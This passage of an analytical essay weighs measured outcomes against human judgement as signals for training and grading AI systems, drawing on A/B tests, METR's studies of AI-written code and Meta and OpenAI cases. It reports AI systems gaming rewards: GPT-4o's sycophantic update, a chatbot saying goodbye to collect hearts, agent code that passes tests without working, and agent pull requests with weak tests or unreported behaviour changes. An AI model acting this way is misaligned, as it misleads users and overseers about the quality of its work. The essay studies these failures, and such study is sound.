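Companies that run many A/B tests have a record of how often opinions about what will work are right, because their teams usually build and test only ideas that somebody thought would help. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives lower success rates for heavily optimised products, about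 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search.

These figures show that an expert's support for an idea is weak evidence that it will work. They are a less reliable measure of how badly experts judge, because a team can sensibly test an idea that it gives a one-in-ten chance if the test is cheap and a success would be valuable. To measure errors in judgment, a company would have to record how confident its teams were before each test. A test on too few users can also miss a small but real improvement.

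Low success rates also make the measurements less trustworthy. Suppose one idea in ten helps, a test detects 80% of those, and 2.5% of useless ideas appear to help by chance. Out of 1,000 ideas, the company would see 80 real successes and about 22 false ones, so roughly a fifth of its apparent successes would be wrong. Testing is still much better than launching all 1,000 ideas, but a company that wants to be sure of a particular success should run that test again.

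### Misjudging results that have already happened

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial of AI programming tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

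This trial is mainly evidence that measurement is more accurate than people's impressions. The forecast was wrong, and the developers still got the direction of the effect wrong after they had finished the work, so waiting for the consequences didn't correct them. The trial is much weaker evidence that raters judge too early, although people sometimes cite it against judging work in advance.

The study by Becker and colleagues also complicates the idea that a report after the event is grounded. A diner can say whether a cake was tasty because the question is about the diner's own experience. But a developer who says that AI saved time is comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. The study relied on developers' own reports of how long each task took, but it could measure AI's effect because it used random assignment, as in an A/B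 test. Customers who say that a new checkout page is faster than the old one may be making the same kind of guess as the developers.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, shows that measurement can also go wrong. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the study probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which makes it unclear how much time to count for each task. The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it remains good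 evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed.

### Systems that learn from production measurements

Large companies already use measurements from real use to train AI systems or to choose between candidate programs. These cases show whether the method can work outside a laboratory. To show that it works better than human judgement, a company would also have to run the same procedure with people's opinions as the reward. In the three best-known cases, the published comparison is with something else.

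Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the tool's language model on how past ads had performed. They collected sets of ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. The preferences therefore came from what thousands of viewers did rather than from a paid rater's opinion. Training otherwise followed the usual steps of RLHF, with an added penalty for long texts. A reward model that learned from pairs of ads ranked similar ads better than one that predicted click rates directly.

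In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those with the new model got a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those with the old one. This is a relative increase of 6.7%. Based on the standard error, the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be very small. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

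The old model was trained to imitate selected examples of good ads, and the new model was the old one with the extra training. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of more training, new data and a reward based on clicks. To isolate the effect of the reward, Meta would have needed a third group whose model had the same extra training, but on raters' choices between the same pairs of ads. The trial also judged the new model by click rate, the metric it had been trained to raise. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers usually want purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A higher click rate is therefore only indirect evidence that the ads were more useful.

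*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips, without needing to retrain its language model. It searches for better kernels by scoring candidates and building on the good ones. Speed matters greatly because Meta makes hundreds of trillions of ad-ranking predictions a day. The system's kernels reportedly run up to 17 times as fast as standard versions in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and take hours instead of weeks to develop.

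The figure of 17 is the best case, not the average. It also compares a new kernel with a general-purpose one, so it includes everything the system contributes, such as its search method and its notes on Meta's own chips. It doesn't show how well the same search would do if an expert picked the promising candidates. *KernelEvolve* also reports that the system's kernels passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, but Zhu and colleagues found that this benchmark's tests accepted many incorrect programs, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds.

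A kernel can also be useful because it lets a chip run an operation it otherwise couldn't. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one step in preparing the data, Meta may have to send that step to a separate group of servers. For one model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with this arrangement and 61 without it. A mediocre kernel that fills such a gap can be more useful than an excellent one for an operation that already runs well, but a score based only on speed would wrongly rank the excellent one higher.

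*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Google DeepMind. In one application, the system improved the rule that Google's data centres use to assign jobs to machines. A poor assignment can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so no other job fits. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then deployed the best rule and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

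That figure compares the new rule with Google's existing one, so it shows that the new rule is better, but not that a measured score found it more effectively than expert judgement would have. Google also had a rival rule from deep reinforcement learning, which learned from measured results too. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. People's views about the code therefore helped decide which rule to use, even though the main goal was easy to measure.

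### Cost, auditing and flattery

Supporters of measured outcomes also argue that measurement is cheaper at scale. Wen and colleagues paid raters $1.50 to $3 for each answer about a passage, so judging 100,000 attempts that way would cost $150,000 to $300,000. Timing 100,000 page loads costs almost nothing. But RLHF needs only a limited number of paid judgements, because the reward model scores the rest. Measurement also has drawbacks other than price. The shop would need about 24 weeks of traffic to detect a small rise in errors, and every bad patch it tried would cause problems for customers. Meta and Google avoided some of these problems by using past data and a simulator, but past ads can't show how people will react to a new style of writing, and a simulator can be wrong.

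Measured outcomes are also easier to audit. Anyone with the shop's logs can recalculate the load time and check whether the page met its target, which isn't possible with an engineer's feeling that a patch is tidy. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faults in SWE-bench because somebody had written the tests down. But raters can also write down their reasons, as Wen's did. And an audit doesn't show whether the owner chose the right things to measure. That choice is a human judgement, and people may be less likely to question it when the figure is precise.

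Finally, flattery can't change a physical measurement such as a temperature reading. RLHF tends to make models agree with people too readily, and Liang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. On a test of how often a model changes its answer to suit the user, where lower is better, their base model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, while training on later feedback lowered it to 0.667. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. Whether measurement protects against flattery also depends on what is measured. Clicks and return visits measure people's reactions, so flattery can raise them. Even a measurement that involves no people can reward work that only looks good, as the two easy tests did for Wen's programs.

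### Where the argument is weakest

The argument works well for the checkout page because the owner wants something that a server can time. It works less well when the overseer cares about how the agent gets a result. A bank may want fewer unpaid loans, but not if the agent achieves this by turning down a whole neighbourhood. A patient may want to give informed consent to a treatment even if the doctor would have chosen the same one. Some of these requirements can become guardrail conditions, but others, such as the requirement that an explanation be honest, need somebody to look at what the agent did.

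In other kinds of work, the people who read or use the product decide how good it is, and there may be no further result to measure. Jiang and colleagues say that in creative writing and open-ended conversation, human preferences are often the closest available thing to a clear objective. A publisher can count a novel's sales, but a publisher who wants good novels wouldn't define a good novel as one that sells well.

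Some results are measurable but can't be traced to the agent. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming might use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. Those levels depend on every power station, forest and car in the world, so the effect of one agent's advice would be far too small to detect, and there is no control group to compare against. Results can also take too long. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that testing a new drug takes time, however good the AI that designed it.

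Measurement is also weak when the worst outcome is rare and can't be undone. Suppose the new checkout page gets through a week of 10,000 loads without leaking anyone's card details. If leaks happen independently, a page that averages three leaks a week still has a 5% chance of having none in a given week. Waiting longer would give the owner better evidence, but every leak in the meantime would harm a customer. It would be better to have somebody who understands payment systems read the patch before it goes live.

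## What expert review catches that the measurements miss

A careful reader might notice more than security faults in a patch. Code can pass every test and still be confusing, duplicate code the organization already has, or make the next change harder. METR, whose trial of AI programming tools found that developers misjudged their own speed, has twice asked reviewers to examine AI-written code that an automated test had already graded.

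### Eighteen tasks and one agent

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from two open-source projects in the earlier trial. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the human authors had written. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

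They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. So even when the agent had the main function right, about a third of the original work remained. The table shows how many submissions had each kind of fault:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
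| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two columns are similar, which suggests that passing the tests does little to predict the other faults. But the second column describes only four submissions. Even if half of the agent's test-passing work were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable submission about 6% of the time. The repair times are also rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so a small team would probably require less. METR used a simple agent that it had spent only a few hours adjusting.

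Many of these faults are also easy to measure. For example, a program can report formatting errors in seconds. The tests missed the faults because nobody had written checks for them, so this comparison is better evidence against relying on one narrow test than against measurement in general.

### Maintainers who didn't know who wrote the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better study. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three popular Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs) for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what.

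The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. The project had already accepted each of these once, so a perfectly consistent reviewer would have accepted nearly all of them. METR therefore divides every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark's test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the submissions that pass the tests, even after accounting for the maintainers' inconsistency.

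Dividing the merge rate by 68% gives the true share of good changes only if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, a merge rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The two published gaps imply an adjusted gap of about 16 points if the baseline is 55% and about 30 points if it is 81%. The gap therefore looks real, but its size depends a good deal on how inconsistent the reviewers were.

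Some of the inconsistency probably came from the setting, since the maintainers were reading old issues without the automated checks they normally rely on. They also judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections concerned finishing touches. But even when METR counted any submission that reached this 80% mark as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

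Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Better tests might have caught the last two. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its passing code didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

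The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR also estimated how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

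The study's other limits bias its result in different directions. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favours the agents, since every submission that passed in the earlier comparison had that fault. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR says better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every submission that failed the tests. A small check supported this, finding a wrongly rejected solution on one of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that reject correct work. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failed submissions, the true gap is smaller. The blinding was also imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a human change or recognise an AI's style.

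### What about newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated this blind review on later models, and METR's data are too thin to show that models have stopped getting better at programming. The study covers five models, and METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The blog Entropic Thoughts argues that merge rates have stopped rising, because a flat line predicts them slightly better than an upward one, and concludes that language models haven't become better at programming for over a year. It concedes that nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for newer models.

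The nearest thing to an update is the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers wrote tests, scoring guides and other checks to define "mergeable" for their own projects. Cognition reports that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 in first place in October 2026 with a score of 54.6. The score combines performance on hidden tests with a weighted rating of code quality, so it isn't the percentage of the model's work that maintainers would merge. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin, so an independent blind review would be stronger evidence.

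### Approving what nobody measured

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, as the shop's engineers did when they approved the cache. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that AI agents had proposed to make open-source software more efficient. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they ran some of the changes.

Maintainers had decided on 1,105 of these changes and merged 57% of them. Only about one in six reported a measurement, such as a timing or a memory figure. Changes with a measurement were slightly less likely to be merged (15% of merged changes had one, compared with 20% of rejected ones), but this difference was no longer significant once Qi and colleagues controlled for which agent wrote the change. Reviewers requested a measurement in only 13 of the 480 rejections and gave no reason for 61% of them.

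The project's history predicted the decision better. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Many decisions were also very quick. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged an agent's fix four minutes after opening the request. The fix was meant to store the data behind a sound's spectrogram so that zooming wouldn't require recalculating it. But the code never sets the value it uses to recognise audio it has already processed, so it still recalculates the data.

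Qi and colleagues then ran two samples of changes before and after the fix:

| Result | Rejected changes that reported a measurement | Merged changes that altered a test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes run | 23 | 30 |
| Met the standard for success | 6 | 18 |
| Some improvement, but too little | 4 | 3 |
| No improvement shown | 13 | 9 |

The two columns can't show whether maintainers tend to pick the better changes, because the two groups were tested differently. For the rejected group, an AI agent ran each version three times, usually on a workload it had made up, and a claim held if the gain was at least half of what the agent had promised. Each merged change ran 12 times per version at three sizes, and had to be at least 5% faster and reach any figure its author had claimed. The merged sample also overrepresents small changes that are easy to run in isolation, and their gains vanish easily,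 so 9 in 30 may be too high for merged changes in general.

A second problem matters more for a shop. Fourteen of the 30 merged changes altered the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One, a rate limiter meant to hold back clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

Asking for tests wouldn't necessarily have helped. In 17 of the 28 cases where the change's own tests could run on the old code, they passed on it too, so they couldn't show that the change had improved anything. One agent wrote a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. Weak tests are common in agents' work. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2%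 had weak checks of the result or no explicit check at all.

Expert review isn't to blame for all of this, because often there wasn't any. Only about 40% of the merged changes had a review or comment from another account, and many developers merged their own agent's work. Still, the results are consistent with METR's, since maintainers may reject working code because it is clumsy and also accept a speed-up that doesn't exist.

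### Work without a test to run

Some work can be graded only by human judgement. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, which produce work such as reports, slides and spreadsheets. A program can check that a legal memo has the right headings, but not that a client could rely on it. OpenAI therefore had experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Two human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders about 66% of the time. Although the two rates were close, OpenAI still treated the human grades as the standard.

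The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design. Its graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. They agreed about 94% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when graders reject almost everything. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. These first results are now too old to show what current systems can do.

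### Can every objection become a condition?

Supporters of expert review often say that experts apply standards they can't fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. If the supporters are right, no list of conditions on the outcome, however long, can replace a reviewer.

The overseer can turn the reason for each rejection into another condition. If a reviewer complains about missing documentation, the shop can require documentation from then on. But that doesn't mean anyone could write a complete list in advance, because the next patch may have a fault that nobody has seen before. Writing such lists also takes a lot of time. The maintainers who worked for Cognition spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 4,000 hours for a set of 100. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many companies will use, but not for a single change to a checkout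 page.

Some objections are easier to measure than others. A program can immediately check parts of readability, such as formatting, types and the length of functions, but the rest is harder to reduce to simple measurements. Qi and colleagues took 40 pairs of changes, each with one merged and one rejected change by the same agent to the same project, and asked a Claude Opus model which of the two it would merge. It chose the merged one in 33 pairs. Guessing would be right in about 20, always choosing the shorter change in 23, and always choosing the change that deleted a larger share of lines in 24. The model mostly objected to code that was hard to read or that added machinery the problem didn't need.

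So a careful reader can see something in the code that these simple counts miss. The reader here was a language model, which suggests that the standard can be automated even though it is hard to write down. (The changes are public, so the model may also have seen some of the outcomes in its training data.) The automated judgement still isn't a measured outcome, because nobody has had to work with the code yet. To get a measurement, a team could hide a bug in the new code and time how long an engineer who hadn't seen the code before took to find the bug.

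Fit with the codebase can also be checked immediately, but only by someone who knows what is already there. In GitButler, a tool for managing code, an agent added a new service to store users' names and email addresses so the program wouldn't keep looking them up. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache. The new service might have passed a speed test, but no speed test could show that it was in the wrong place. Some projects have many written rules about such things, and *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) benchmarks whether coding agents follow them. GitButler could now add a rule against separate caches, but someone who knows about the query system would still have to write it.

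Reviewers may also call a change a poor fit because they distrust AI. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge a change openly made by an agent than a person's change of the same type in the same project. Yet in matched pairs, an automated check found new signs of wasteful configuration in 10.4% of the agent changes and 10.3% of the human ones. The maintainers may have seen real faults that the check doesn't cover, or they may have been less willing to accept a change because an agent made it. Hiding the author from reviewers, as METR did, makes the second explanation less likely.

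Nobody can measure future upkeep when the patch arrives. A reviewer who says the code will be hard to maintain is making a prediction, and it can be as wrong as the engineers' approval of the cache. The shop could record how many hours its engineers spend on the checkout code over the next year and how often their changes break something. But it has only one codebase, so it can't tell how the year would have gone without the patch.

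Researchers can get round this by having an agent and people extend copies of the same project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares how often the next requested change passes hidden tests when it builds on an agent's code with how often it passes when it builds on human code. After four requests, the difference across 11 comparisons ranged from 2.8 points in favour of the human code to 3.1 points in favour of the agent's, and only one of the 95% intervals excluded zero. This is some evidence against the view that agents' code quickly becomes hard to extend. But four requests is a small part of a program's life, and a pass rate doesn't measure how much work each change took. METR raises the possibility that poor readability will matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because good documentation and clear code seem useful to anyone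 working on a large project.

Other objections depend on what the software is for. In one project that Qi and colleagues describe, an agent postponed some slow loading steps until the program first needed them, and reported that start-up time had fallen from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change because every session needs those steps, so users would wait just as long a moment later. The measurement may have been accurate, but it didn't reflect anything users would notice.

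The shop's cache raises the same kind of question. Whether it is safe to keep a shipping price for an hour depends on how often the delivery company changes its prices and who pays when the stored price is wrong. The owner can add a guardrail condition on the age of stored prices once somebody asks about this, but reading the server's logs wouldn't prompt anyone to ask.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Respondents said their willingness to review AI-written changes depended partly on whether the author could explain the change in terms of the project and whether someone would take responsibility for it after the merge. A condition can require that someone be named as responsible, but the owner still has to find a person who understands the patch well enough to take that responsibility.

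## When the metric is itself a human reaction

Customers and users mostly show their opinion of an agent's work by clicking, buying, complaining or leaving, rather than stating it as reviewers do. A user-reaction metric is a production metric that counts these responses, such as thumbs-up ratings, accepted code suggestions, return visits or support conversations that end without a complaint. The click rate that Meta used to train its ad-writing model is an example. Servers record these metrics, as instruments record load time, but they count people's choices, so they are also a kind of preference.

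Silver and Sutton count likes as grounded signals because a like follows something the agent did. But people often react before they know the outcome. Someone who clicks on a suggested search has read the suggestion but not the answer, and a programmer who accepts a line of code usually hasn't run it. Both are judging in advance, much as a paid rater does. A return visit the following week comes late enough to reflect some of the consequences.

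### What one click can show

Suppose the agent working on the checkout page adds a button for paying in four instalments. The owner could take a customer's click on it as evidence for any of four claims:

| Claim | Assumption needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The customer clicked the button | The log records deliberate clicks by people | The page moved just as the customer tapped |
| The customer wanted to pay in instalments at that moment | The customer understood the button and could easily have chosen something else | The customer thought it was the only way to pay |
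| The customer endorses the choice on reflection | What the customer wanted then matches what the customer wants after thinking it over | The customer regrets an expensive impulse |
| Paying in instalments was good for the customer | The customer judges their own interests correctly | The customer is content but hasn't noticed the late fees |

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. To test the last three assumptions, the owner would have to ask customers what they thought the button did, ask them a month later whether they would choose it again, and check how many had paid late fees. Collecting a million more clicks would not test those assumptions.

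Reactions can also understate a benefit. A fraud check that sends a code to the customer's phone annoys customers, and some will abandon their purchases, but it may still protect them.

### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

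The model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. The user looks at items one at a time, and each takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The reflective part gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, after which items are worth nothing to it. It reaches that point with probability 1 − q after each item. Also after each item, the user moves on to the next by impulse with probability p. Otherwise the reflective part decides, and leaves if it has had enough.

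The user therefore values 1/(1 − q) items on average and then looks at p/(1 − p) more on impulse, which gives:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5 and W = 1, four versions of a platform would compare like this:

| Version | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
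| Content stays interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Content is harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Content is harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4 |

A platform that measures only visit length can't distinguish the two 14-item versions, though one is worth seven times as much to the user. If the platform keeps raising p, visits lengthen to about 15 items. Once p passes 5/6, the net value of a visit is negative, so the user's reflective part, which decides whether to visit at all, chooses not to. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for heavy users who suddenly quit.

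In this model, return visits are better evidence than time spent, because the user's reflective part controls them. They are still a coarse measure, since the user comes back whether a visit is worth 7 or 1. The model assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth and that their reflective wishes are the ones that count. Somebody who enjoys an evening of silly videos might reasonably reject the second assumption. A model alone can't show how often real platforms have this problem.

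### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for the problem on Twitter, now X. In 2023 its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February of that year, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, and their ratings included whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

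The chronological list was there to separate the algorithm's effect from the users' choices. Without it, a feed full of angry tweets might only mean that the user follows angry people. Compared with that list, the tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users felt slightly worse about those opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. They did not prefer the political tweets it picked, even though the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site in Twitter's own randomised experiments.

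Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's selection to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their rankings retain users. Instead, readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey.

But asking people what they want doesn't settle what they endorse on reflection. Someone rating about twenty tweets in a paid survey may answer quickly, or may describe the tastes they would like to have. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's existing views. If seeing opposing views is good for people, what they say they want can also be a poor guide to what benefits them.

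Companies treat clicks differently. *AIGQ* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Alibaba's Taobao. The system treats clicked suggestions as "high-confidence positive feedback" and uses predicted clicks as part of its training reward. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's international business, warns that shoppers may click on a suggested question that the shopping assistant can't answer, or one about a product feature that doesn't exist. Its researchers instead rewarded suggestions that a language model judged answerable, accurate and informative. In a live test, their final system brought in 8.47% more orders than a baseline.

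The baseline in that test was apparently trained on the same quality reward, so the test measured the other parts of the method, not whether rewarding quality works better than rewarding clicks. Across the three groups, however, the systems that the judge had rated higher in advance also got more engagement, so the ratings predicted how users would react.

### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on reactions from people using Meta AI. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they tested whether new users' feedback on their first day predicted that they would still be active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they had sent.

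Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction over thumbs-up and thumbs-down. When a user's share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of returning were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. (Odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so an 8% increase moves a 50% chance of returning to about 52%.)

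This is a correlation between users, and it doesn't show that making a chatbot's replies more lovable brings people back. People who enjoy chatting may both give more hearts and return more often. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, and the most successful version raised that to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the share in the regression means hearts per message, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report live results for hearts but not for retention.

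Researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a 0.95 correlation with the hearts those chatbots received in live tests. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

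| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user repeatedly types gibberish and gets a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell. Users tend not to reward refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse.

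Hearts went up mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because that score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. The table therefore shows that users and annotators preferred different things, and neither column measures whether anyone was better off. Han and colleagues preferred the middle weight because it clearly raised the predicted hearts and reduced helpfulness only slightly.

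### The GPT-4o update that people liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of its sycophantic model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI has not published a test with the ratings removed, so outsiders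 cannot tell how much they contributed.

Before release, results from automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery among its launch checks, and it chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

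The A/B test offered less protection than it appeared to. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on ratings teaches a model to please people in a way that is bad for them, a test that counts ratings will record an improvement. Random assignment shows that the new model caused the extra approval, but not that the approval was deserved. A useful check would have needed different evidence, such as a count of how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan.

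None of the experts explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style, so they can't be credited with finding the fault. This is also a single case that became famous because the release went wrong. To know how far to trust such impressions, OpenAI would need to count how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. It has nevertheless said it will now block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

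### Code that users keep

Coding assistants have a reaction that seems harder to win by flattery, since a programmer who accepts bad code has to live with it. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

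0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Somebody at Cursor has to choose that threshold, which amounts to deciding how many interruptions one useful suggestion is worth.

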